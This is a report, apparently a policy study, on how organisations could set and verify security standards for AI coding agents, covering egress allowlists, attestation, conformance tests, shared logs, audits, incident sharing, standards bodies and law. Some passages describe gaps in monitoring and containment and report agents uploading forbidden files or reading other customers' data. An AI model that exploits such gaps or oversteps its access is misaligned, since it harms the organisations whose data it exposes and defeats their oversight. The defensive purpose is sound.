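Few manufacturers have adopted the standard. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey which found that most commercial manufacturers did not publish MUD files. In *From Source Code to Network Profile*, Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) still call adoption "limited" seven years after the standard was published. Lear anticipated the reason in an early draft, writing that developers have no incentive to describe a device's needs unless networks would otherwise refuse to connect it. Suppliers of agent software would lack the same incentive until enough customers blocked unlisted destinations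 by default.

Accurate files are also hard to write. *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of Internet of Things Devices* (Watrobski, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) defines an accurate file as one that lists every connection a device needs and no others. It warns that even the manufacturer may be unable to write a completely accurate file, because a device's behaviour changes with settings, software updates and use. One existing tool needs four to six months of recorded traffic to write a file, and may still miss rare events such as error recovery.

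*Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* (He, Bryson and colleagues) tests whether allowlists made in one place work in another. The researchers recorded the traffic of 24 popular home devices in a US laboratory, then allowed each device to contact only the recorded destinations. Six of the 24 later stopped working in the same laboratory. When they connected the devices through Germany, 11 stopped working, partly because some services use different host names in each region.

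The researchers then built lists from years-old data that households had contributed. Lists of exact host names often failed, but when they allowed whole domains, 17 devices worked normally, five mostly worked and two stopped. The broader rules transferred better because they permitted more connections. But if a device uses a public cloud, allowing the cloud company's whole domain may also allow connections to other customers' servers, including an attacker's.

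A coding agent would be harder to describe than these devices. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) notes that MUD was never meant for general-purpose computers, because their manufacturers cannot predict what they will contact. A's coding agent is more like such a computer than a thermostat. B's ticket service, however, has few functions, and B knows which requests they require. A published description would therefore be more accurate for a tool or service than for an agent. It would also need more detail than MUD allows. MUD rules name hosts and ports but not paths, so a MUD file for A's agent would open the whole code host.

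MUD also shows why a network should not let a device choose its own rules. Most MUD systems accept the web address a device announces without checking that the rules file there belongs to that device, so a compromised device can claim another product's looser rules. A's gateway should therefore choose each agent's policy based on the agent's verified identity.

### Formats, published lists and task templates

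Organisations could share egress rules at three levels of detail:

| Candidate | What companies would share | What Company A would still decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule format | Field names and how a gateway interprets them | Every destination and limit | Existing products use different fields and matching rules |
| Supplier's published list | The hosts, methods and paths that a service uses | Which of them the task needs | Suppliers must keep it current and may list too much |
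| Task template | A starting policy for one type of work | Its own projects, accounts and suppliers | Similar tasks may need different access |

A common format would be the easiest to agree on, but it would not restrict anything by itself. Current formats also differ in what their rules can express and how they are applied. *Avalon-M1* reads allow and deny rules in order, OpenShell ties destinations to programs, and *AgentBouncer* also checks the body of a request. If A converted its policy to a format without program names, `pip` could contact the code host. A standard would have to define the order of rules, the meaning of wildcards and what a gateway does with a field it cannot enforce. It would be safest for the gateway to reject any policy containing such a field.

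*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how well a single shared list would work across many coding tasks. The researchers tested 12 agents on 89 tasks under a strict policy that combined one fixed list of permitted destinations with read-only system files and reduced privileges. They confirmed that 82 of the tasks could be solved under this policy. The other seven required something it forbade.

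Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strict policy, by up to 18.3 percentage points, but the network list may have caused little of the drop. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, completed 71.9 per cent of tasks without restrictions, 56.6 per cent after losing only its administrator rights, and 53.9 per cent under the full policy. One shared list therefore seems compatible with most coding work. But a list that serves many different tasks will usually permit more access than any one task needs, and Company A's own policy lists only four hosts.

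A list from supplier B could be much narrower. B could publish separate rules for opening a ticket, adding a comment and attaching a file, and A would choose the ones its agent needed. When B moved its service, it would update the list for all its customers, who would otherwise each discover the change from a failed request.

Task templates would combine such lists. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which adds security controls to the assistant OpenClaw, starts with a default policy for several services. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), these include GitHub, the npm package registry and Telegram. This default is convenient for an assistant, but A's coding agent doesn't need a messaging service. A template for "repair a Python test" could contain only package registry rules and a placeholder for the project. A would then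 add B's rule for opening tickets.

Automatic updates would need a safeguard, because B could add a destination that A had never reviewed. If B signed each version of its list, A's gateway could accept removals immediately and hold additions for approval. A removal might interrupt a repair, but it wouldn't give A's agent any new access.

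## How one organisation could check another's controls

Supplier B cannot see company A's file or egress rules. It receives a ticket with a token that names A's coding agent, along with A's assurance that the agent runs in a sandbox. If A had switched the sandbox off, the ticket would look the same. B could trust A's assurance or ask for evidence, such as a signed report from A's machine, test results, logs or an audit.

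### Remote attestation

Attestation is signed evidence of what software and configuration a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved. It is an IETF reference model, not a protocol. The attester, here A's machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements expected from a machine in good order. The relying party, here B's ticket service, uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow.

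The verifier could be a cloud provider or a specialist firm. According to a March 2026 draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to assess evidence itself.

A measurement is usually a hash of a program. Each layer of the machine measures the next one before starting it. Firmware that is hard to alter measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure the sandbox software and its policy. A compromised sandbox therefore cannot report a false hash for itself, provided the layers beneath it are sound. The hardware manufacturer vouches for the key that signs the evidence.

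For A's ticket, the exchange could work like this:

1. The verifier sends A's machine a random number, so that A cannot reuse old evidence.
2. The machine signs its measurements together with that number.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.
4. It issues a signed result that expires soon, such as "meets the Connected profile for Linux".
5. The agent sends this result to B with the ticket. B checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules.

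Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because A can show the same result to several suppliers. In their background-check model, A sends the evidence to B, which forwards it to a verifier. B can then choose the verifier, but may see details of A's systems. In both models, B needs to understand only the verifier's result, not the evidence.

### What attestation would not tell supplier B

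The verifier can recognise a published kernel or a sandbox image signed by Red Hat, because their suppliers can publish reference values. Nobody outside A has a reference value for A's own policy. The verifier can use a hash to confirm that the policy has not changed, but not to tell whether it exposes the production passwords. Someone would have to compare the policy itself with a profile, so A would have to show it to the verifier.

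The evidence can also go out of date. OpenShell can load new network rules without restarting the sandbox, so a measurement taken at launch may not match the rules in force later. Organisation A would need to produce new evidence after each rule change.

Evidence about one machine also does not cover an agent that an engineer runs on a laptop. If the evidence includes a public key whose private half stays on the attested machine, B can partly address this by accepting only tickets signed with that private key. But an agent on the laptop could still use B's website through an engineer's account, and the attested agent could still send a harmful ticket.

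### The confidential mode of Nitro Sandboxes

AWS's Nitro Sandboxes give each workload its own virtual machine and have two modes. The isolated mode protects the host from the workload, while the confidential mode also protects the workload from whoever operates the host (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*). Only the confidential mode offers attestation, in which the Nitro hypervisor produces a cryptographic proof of the code running in the sandbox. A customer can set AWS's key management service (KMS) to release a decryption key only if the proof matches an approved version.

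AWS's documentation describes a similar use of attestation in Nitro Enclaves, an earlier product. The attestation document contains hashes of the enclave's image and applications, along with a public key. KMS checks that the document came from a valid source, then encrypts its reply with that key so that only the attested environment can read it.

If confidential sandboxes work the same way, A could encrypt its credential for B's ticket service and have KMS release the key only to the approved sandbox. An altered sandbox could not then open tickets. But A sets that condition and could relax it without telling B. To rely on it, B would have to control the key or check A's attestation documents.

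According to AWS, enclaves started in debug mode produce attestation documents whose measurements are all zeros. So B's software must compare the measurements as well as check the signature. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes the process for customers who build their own checks. For ordinary rented machines, AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a way to prove to "any party" that only trusted software is running. The customer must first build a machine image designed for attestation and work out its reference measurements.

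Rules in AWS's network settings stop an agent from making unauthorised outbound connections. Cross points out that the sandbox does not do this, and a hash of the sandbox does not cover those rules. A would therefore also have to supply evidence about its supervisor and network rules. Birkholz and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement for a device with several parts, in which one part collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. A small company is unlikely to build this itself, but a platform supplier could build it once for all its customers.

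### A conformance suite for Company A's agent

A conformance test performs a fixed action and compares the result with the one the standard requires. Four tests would cover the main promises that A makes to B:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file | Puts a harmless marked file outside the project and tries to read it with the file tool, the shell and a script | All three attempts fail, and the marked text appears in no output | Reading the failing test |
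| Unlisted destination | Sets up a server that the policy omits and tries to contact it by name and by address | The server receives nothing, and A's log shows each refusal | Downloading a package from the registry |
| Expired credential | Sends a ticket with a token that expired ten minutes ago | B refuses the request and creates no ticket | Opening a ticket with a new token |
| Stop order | Orders the agent to stop while a program it started is still running | Within 30 seconds, every process has ended, all connections have closed and A issues no new tokens | Starting a new session after approval |

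Without the last column, a broken sandbox that blocked everything would pass. The ten minutes allow for differences between clocks. The 30-second limit is an example, and a real profile would set its own. The stop test should also record how long B keeps accepting a token issued before the stop order, since A cannot cancel that token on its own.

B can run the expired-credential test itself, because its own service has to refuse the token. It can also see whether requests stop arriving after a stop order. The file and destination tests take place inside A's systems, so B needs a tester it trusts there. If A runs them, B again has to rely on A's own report.

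Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance*, published by Docker, includes a test exercise of this kind. It builds on an earlier walkthrough in which Roy ran Claude Code in a Docker sandbox. Roy blocked outbound access, allowed the destinations the task needed, and then examined requests to other destinations, including telemetry. Roy and Narang consider it most useful to see a real request fail at the boundary. Their new exercise uses the example of a bank administrator to test Docker's network and file controls, but it does not test the other two controls they describe, which manage credentials and access to tools. The article promotes a product Docker sells. The exercise could help A find mistakes in its own settings, but B would learn more if an independent tester ran it.

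Roy and Narang also report an outside test of Grok Build, a coding agent. A researcher known as Cereblab planted fake secrets in a code repository and recorded the agent's network traffic. The agent's software was uploading the repository in the background, including files the researcher had told the model not to read. It had uploaded about 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB repository when the recording ended. Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads.

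According to Cereblab's timeline, a server change ended whole-repository uploads on 13 July 2026. The same test could have failed on 12 July and passed on 14 July without any change to the customer's machine. A later server change could reverse the result, so a test report needs a date, and the tester has to repeat the suite regularly.

### Common security logs

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events common field names, so that one company's tools can read another's logs. OpenShell uses version 1.7. Red Hat says that widely used monitoring products such as Splunk and QRadar understand the format without custom software. OpenShell can also print each event as a short line. If a script run by A's agent tried to contact an unlisted site, the line might read:

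```
NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/python3(212) -> files.example:443
         [policy:- engine:opa] [reason: endpoint not in policy]
```

The line lists the program and its process number, the destination, the decision, and the engine that made it. The dash after `policy` means no policy matched. For an allowed connection, the policy's name appears there instead.

The full OCSF record can hold much more, some of it confidential:

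| OCSF field | What it records | What it could reveal to B |
|---|---|---|
| `actor` | The program and account that acted | An engineer's account name |
| `dst_endpoint` | The destination | A's other suppliers and customers |
| `http_request` | The method and web address | Project names and search terms |
| `file` | The file's name and location | Clients or unreleased products |
| `process` | A program and its command line | Passwords included in a command |
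| `disposition` | Whether the system allowed or blocked the action | Very little |
| `firewall_rule` | The rule behind the decision | How A has arranged its defences |

In the example line, `/usr/bin/python3` identifies a program that may exist in all of A's sandboxes. To connect the event to the coding agent, the record must also include the agent's verified identity and the session in which it acted. Red Hat lists SPIFFE-based identity among OpenShell's planned features.

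A could send B only the log events that concern B's service, each with the time, the agent's identifier, the decision and the policy version. B could then compare them with its own records. Suppose B received 41 tickets from A's agent in November, but A's supervisor logged only 40. Either the extra ticket bypassed the supervisor or A's log is incomplete, and B has good reason to ask which. This comparison takes little effort, but it would not show B what the agent sent to other companies or any refused attempts that A left out.

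NVIDIA recommends keeping unalterable records outside the agent's control, which stops the agent from editing the records of what it did. Organisation A's administrators still decide what the system records.

### Independent audit

An auditor can check things that no machine reports, such as who may change the policy, whether teams register their agents, and whether anyone reviews refused requests. NVIDIA lists incomplete audit evidence among the common gaps in agent systems. Approvals are vague, revoking access is slow, and the records are not enough to explain an incident. An auditor could look for these faults by asking for the complete record of one of A's past repairs, from the engineer's request to the final push. OpenShell marks rules that it approved automatically, so the auditor could also count how many took effect without human review.

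How useful an audit is to B depends on what it covers. Roy and Narang note that a SOC 2 examination, a common audit of service companies, tests whether the relevant controls operate as described. If A describes its control as a rule on the agent's file tool, the auditor can confirm that the rule works even though it does not apply to shell commands. B therefore has to read the description of the controls as well as the auditor's opinion. A common baseline would make this easier, because A could no longer choose its own description.

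A can reuse some audits of its suppliers. AWS (2026) lists a 2023 review in which NCC, an outside security firm, examined the security claims for the Nitro system. The review could support A's claims about the hypervisor beneath its sandbox, but not those about its own policy.

### SAFE and the sharing of near misses

Incident reports would show B how A's controls had failed. On 4 August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a proposal for a confidential reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it, citing NASA's aviation safety reporting system as a model. In September, the Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a request for comments.

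Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the duties in the draft. Members would report cases in which an AI system accesses another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. The draft sets these deadlines:

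- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative limits allow.
- They report on their repairs within 90 days.

Suppose A's agent found an old credential and used it to read another customer's tickets at B. A would have to report this even if the agent had mistaken B's live service for a test copy, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

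Members would preserve evidence including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the harness is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it has visibility into everything the agent does. But users can reprogram the harness, so investigators would also need the runtime's log to check the harness's record. A member should also revoke any credentials before storing them as evidence.

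SAFE offers members no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Julien Soriano, also of NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the Alliance. A small company without lawyers may hesitate to describe its own failure in writing. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) provides for removing names from reports sent to the US government. Doing the same here would help, but B could not then use the reports to judge A.

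Even if reports named the companies involved, a company with no reported incidents might have good controls or might be failing to notice problems. SAFE could help B more through the reusable tests, machine-readable policies and reference configurations it plans to publish. These could turn one company's near miss into a test that others must pass.

### Which evidence should convince an outsider

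The costs below are rough estimates for a company with a few engineers and one coding agent.

| Method | Cost to a small company | What B can reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|
| A's own test | A few hours | A says that the controls worked |
| Independent conformance test | A few days of a tester's time, repeated after major changes | The routes tested were closed on that date |
| Attestation | Little if a platform supplies it, but months of work otherwise | A particular configuration was running when the verifier checked |
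| Shared logs | Little if the runtime already produces them | A's record of contact with B matches B's own |
| Independent audit | A substantial fee and weeks of staff time | A followed the procedures that the auditor examined |
| Incident sharing | Little until something goes wrong, then staff time and legal advice | A disclosed the failures that B can see |

B needs both an independent test and attestation to believe a claim about a particular ticket. A could have changed its settings the day after the test, so B needs attestation to know exactly which policy was running. Attestation alone would not show whether that policy blocked anything. The tester has to record the hashes of the configuration, and B has to receive an attestation result that links the same hashes to the key that signed the ticket. B can use logs and incident reports to disprove a claim, but not to confirm it. If A claims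 that all its agents comply, an audit is necessary, because a test of one sandbox cannot show that there are no others.

A small company could reduce the cost by renting a sandbox from a provider that has already paid for attestation and testing of the platform. It would then need a tester only for its own policy. Company A could tell B:

> Tickets signed with this key come from sandbox image 3.2 running policy 17. An independent tester ran the suite for the Connected profile on Linux against this image and policy on 20 November 2026, and both passed. This claim does not cover agents on laptops or the text of tickets.

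B would not need this much evidence for every request. A false fault report wastes a few minutes of a support engineer's time, so a valid agent identity and a limit on the number of tickets may be enough. If A's agent could cancel orders or change B's records, B would have good reason to insist on the test and the attestation.

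## Who could set the standard and why organisations would adopt it

Company A's statement to supplier B mentions a test suite for the Connected profile on Linux. NVIDIA describes that profile, but no recognised body has published tests for it. B could rely on the statement only if an organisation both companies accept published the tests and A had a reason to pay for them.

### What each standards body covers

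| Body | Relevant output | Status in late 2026 | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | SP 800-53 and its planned overlays; a project on agent identity | Catalogue in use; no draft overlay for agents; identity project still taking comments | SP 800-53 binds US federal agencies and is voluntary for others | Identity; access and egress in general terms |
| IETF | AIMS; Web Bot Auth, for automated visitors to websites; MUD | Drafts, except MUD (2019) | Voluntary | Identity; egress for connected devices only |
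| OpenID Foundation | Shared Signals; AuthZEN, an interface for asking a policy engine for a decision | Specifications complete | Voluntary | Identity, revocation and access decisions |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Paper on agent identity and access | Out since March 2026 | None | Identity |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol (MCP); OpenSandbox | MCP revised in July; OpenSandbox joined in October | Voluntary | Interfaces to tools and sandboxes, not the strength of isolation |
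| Kubernetes community | Pod Security Standards; network policies | In use | Voluntary | Kernel settings for pods; egress by address and port |
| ISO/IEC | 27001 on information security and 42001 on AI management | In use | Voluntary, though contracts often require certification | Management processes, not technical settings |
| CEN-CENELEC | Standards to support the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Behind schedule for the AI Act | A product that follows a standard listed by the EU is presumed to comply | AI and product security in general |
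| ETSI | EN 304 223 on AI security; standards for products such as operating systems and hypervisors | EN 304 223 in use; the EU asked for the product standards by October 2026 | Voluntary, with the same presumption for listed product standards | AI security in general; parts of a sandbox as separate products |

None of these bodies has published kernel-level controls specifically for agents. The Kubernetes community comes closest, but its levels apply to any program in a pod and don't cover anything running on an engineer's laptop. The bodies have published little more on egress. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of destinations where possible, but they don't provide a format for the list or any entries.

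By comparison, many groups are working on identity standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) looked for duplication between the IETF and the W3C, which writes web standards, and found less than expected. Groups with similar names often work on different problems. For example, the IETF's AIPREF group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, but leaves authenticating crawlers to Web Bot Auth.

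Some identity proposals still overlap. A's agent could show B a Web Bot Auth credential on B's public website and an AIMS credential on B's ticket service. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers much of what AIMS does. The OpenID Foundation's white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), mostly describes existing resources and treats delegated authority and large-scale access control as longer-term questions.

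AuthZEN could help control tool calls. NIST describes it as a standard way for software to communicate with an outside policy engine. It would let A change engines without rewriting its harness, but A would still have to write the rules.

China has moved faster on identity. In *破解“信息孤岛”难题 智能体互联系列7项国家标准发布*, published in Science and Technology Daily, 付 (2026) reports that the country's market regulator approved seven national standards for connecting agents in June 2026. They cover the overall architecture, an identity code, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. Zhu Meina, an official at the regulator, said the regulator would make the identity code mandatory at a suitable time and speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them. None of the seven is about kernel confinement or egress. If B sold in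 both China and Europe, it might have to accept two kinds of agent identity.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST is the body most likely to join these pieces. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, NIST gives the task to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also warns that without confidence in agents and ways for them to work together, developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

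The initiative has three strands, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains in more detail:

- **Industry standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. It also represents US interests in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
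- **Research.** NIST studies how to authenticate agents and develops security evaluations, partly so that customers can compare products.

Much of the activity since the launch continues earlier work. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came out in January, and the identity concept paper came out 12 days before the launch. The identity project has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, according to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST still calls the project "potential" and has not decided whether to build a demonstration.

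Two other documents concern agents less directly. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, sorts AI security guidance by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The November report on incident management lists updates to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work. The renamed center also helped write the October practices, which contain NIST's most specific technical advice for agents this year.

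Meta Intelligence, a technology website, states that NIST planned to release the first version of an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026. Neither NIST's announcement nor its page on the initiative mentions such a profile, and none had appeared by early December, so Company A should not base its plans on it.

### A shared vocabulary for attacks

Companies can't compare test results if they use different names for the same attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible common vocabulary. NIST published this draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute.

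The draft updates an older NIST series. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the new edition focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, so other documents can refer to individual entries.

In the next edition of a test suite, a tester could therefore report that A's sandbox passed against a particular entry in the index, and B would know what the tester had tried. An incident report could cite the same entry.

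However, the vocabulary covers attacks, and some failures, such as the premature shutdown by Microsoft's agent, have no attacker. The October practices supply the terms "control incident" and "near miss" for these cases, but their definitions leave out prompt injection, so a standard would need both vocabularies.

### Contracts and the payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) shows how private contracts can spread a security standard without a law. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB backed the first version in December 2004 and in 2006 founded a council to maintain it. The card companies impose the standard on banks, and the banks write it into their contracts with merchants. The largest merchants pay for an outside assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

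PCI DSS already has an egress rule, which requires organisations to limit outgoing traffic from systems that hold card data to what is necessary and deny the rest. Version 4.0, published in 2022, also lets an organisation meet most requirements by its own method if it documents how the method achieves the stated objective and an assessor tests the method. This combines a default mechanism with a required outcome, and a standard for agents could combine a kernel baseline with outcome profiles in a similar way.

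For agents, B could add a clause to its contract with A requiring an agent credential, an annual independent test and notice of any incident within three days. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) advises companies to cover similar points with their suppliers, including who pays for an unauthorised action and how quickly a customer can revoke an agent's access. It also reports that buyers had begun to ask for MCP support in their requests for proposals by early 2026.

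The card companies had unusual power, though, because a shop that refused their terms could not take cards. B has less power over A. If B refused tickets from A's agent, A's engineers could write the tickets themselves, or A could look for another supplier. A large code host or cloud platform has more influence than B. If a code host accepted automated pushes only from agents with their own credentials, thousands of companies would have to issue those credentials.

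Certification also does not prevent every breach. The US retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing its customers' card data.

### Government purchasing and FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 because US agencies were each assessing the same cloud services. An accredited outside assessor now tests a service against a set of controls from SP 800-53. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the evidence. Congress put the programme into law in 2022 and told agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

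FedRAMP could extend rules for agents to a large market. If NIST finished its single-agent overlay and FedRAMP adopted it, a company that sold a hosted agent to the government would have to meet the overlay's controls. Its commercial customers might benefit too, but they may not if the company runs a separate version of its service for government, as some cloud companies do. FedRAMP would also not cover the agent that A runs on its own machines.

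FedRAMP's costs suggest that a similar scheme for agents could be expensive for small suppliers. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that agencies and cloud companies put the cost of an authorisation at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. By 2023, more than ten years after it began, the programme had authorised only about 300 services. In 2025, FedRAMP started a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks of a small set of security outcomes. That approach suits agent controls because software can repeat a marked-file test every day.

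### What European law requires

Two security duties in the EU's AI Act are relevant to agents. One, in Article 15, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or outputs. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A's coding agent is not on the high-risk list.

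Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them. Neither article mentions system calls, agent credentials or lists of destinations.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over incidents the companies had disclosed.

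The outcome could affect which controls the law covers. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the Act (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, the Act would not require a company to contain an agent during such tests, even if it strictly regulated the finished model.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant because it regulates software and hardware products. It applies to whoever sells a product in the EU, so it would cover the maker of A's coding agent but not A, which only uses the agent. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that runs entirely in the cloud, unless a product needs that service to work.

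| Date | Duty on the maker under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Sell products with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface, security logs and updates |

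The Act requires stricter checks on products it classes as important. These include operating systems, identity management software, hypervisors, container runtimes and firewalls, which are most of the components of an agent's sandbox. Makers of hypervisors, container runtimes and firewalls generally need an outside assessment. A harness is not on the list, so its maker can normally assess its own product. European law will therefore require separate checks on many of the parts, but it will not require anyone to check whether A has put them together correctly.

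A harmonised European standard could fill some of that gap by defining secure defaults for agent software. For instance, it could require a coding agent to start inside a sandbox with no network access until the customer permits a destination. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, so one standard could serve both laws.

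### US bills and state law

The US bills would apply to companies that develop frontier models rather than those that use agents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

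Anthropic has circulated a milder bill in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to change the wording of that provision.

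California already has such a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased model weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. None of these texts specifies how A should confine its coding agent.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. A National Law Review article predicted that regulators would build NIST's work on agents into their requirements, and that plaintiffs' lawyers would cite it in negligence cases as evidence of reasonable care. It based this on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was voluntary when it came out in January 2023 but appeared in executive orders, state AI laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months. The article predicted that what NIST published in 2026 would appear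 in questionnaires and lawsuits by 2027. Courts do not yet have much guidance on agents to cite. A lawyer for B could point to the October practices, but these are not aimed mainly at companies like A.

### Defaults in widely used platforms

Android shows how quickly a platform can spread a kernel-level control. In 2017, Google added a seccomp filter to every app in Android 8.0. The filter blocked 17 of 271 system calls on phones with 64-bit ARM processors, and developers did not have to opt in. Phone makers that want to include Google's app store must also pass compatibility tests that Google publishes, which stop them from removing protections that the platform requires.

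From June 2012, Apple required new programs in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. The makers of BBEdit, a text editor popular with programmers, withdrew it from the store in 2014 because of the restrictions and brought it back in 2019 after Apple loosened them. Coding agents need the same broad access to files and tools as a programmer's editor, so default restrictions that are too strict would push developers towards products without them.

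Makers of coding agents could copy Android's approach by starting every session in a sandbox. This would cover users like those in Prasakis's survey who had never considered using one. Companies would not have to agree on anything, and A would get the sandbox without any extra work. B would gain less, because A might turn the sandbox off and the supplier could change it in an update. Before relying on it, B would need the software to report whether the sandbox was on and how it was configured.

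### Whether to set a standard early or late

People who favour waiting argue that an early standard keeps weak designs in use for longer. The history of PCI DSS is good evidence for this. Researchers had broken WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, by 2001, yet the 2006 version of PCI DSS still allowed shops to use it with extra protection. The council banned it completely only in June 2010. In 2015, the council gave companies until June 2016 to stop using SSL and early TLS, two outdated ways of encrypting connections, then extended the deadline by two years because so many systems depended on them.

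Agent technology changes faster than payment systems. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the MCP version of 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier protocol. The new version no longer relies on servers storing each session's state, and it replaces the opening exchange that set sessions up. A 2025 security standard that tied its checks to those sessions would have needed rewriting within a year.

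An early standard may also favour whoever writes it. In 2016, the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that card companies controlled PCI DSS while shops bore the cost. The companies with staff to spare for work on agent standards include those that sell sandboxes, identity services and policy engines. A rule that named one company's interface would give that company an advantage, even if the design was sound.

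Supporters of an early standard point to the duplicated work before these schemes existed. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies each had their own security programme, so a shop that accepted several cards had to follow several sets of rules. Before FedRAMP, agencies repeated one another's cloud assessments. Company A could face the same problem. If ten suppliers each required a different three-day test of the same sandbox, A would pay for 30 days of testing instead of the three needed for a common suite.

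Late standards have also delayed regulation in Europe. The Commission originally asked CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the date, and the lack of standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Meanwhile, companies are already deploying agents. National Law Review cites a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, in which only 14.4 per cent of organisations said that their agents go live with full security approval. The exact figure deserves caution because a vendor collected it, but Prasakis's survey supports the same conclusion.

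The evidence against acting early mostly concerns particular mechanisms. WEP, SSL and MCP sessions all went out of date, while the PCI DSS rule on outgoing traffic has lasted from the early versions to the current one. Kubernetes replaced PodSecurityPolicy but kept the aim of restricting what a pod may do. An early standard for agents would therefore carry less risk if it stated the required result in its main text and put settings, protocols and version numbers in annexes that expire. PCI DSS sets expiry dates for whole versions. When the council published version 4.0 in March 2022, it kept the previous version valid for two more years and made many of the new requirements optional until March 2025.
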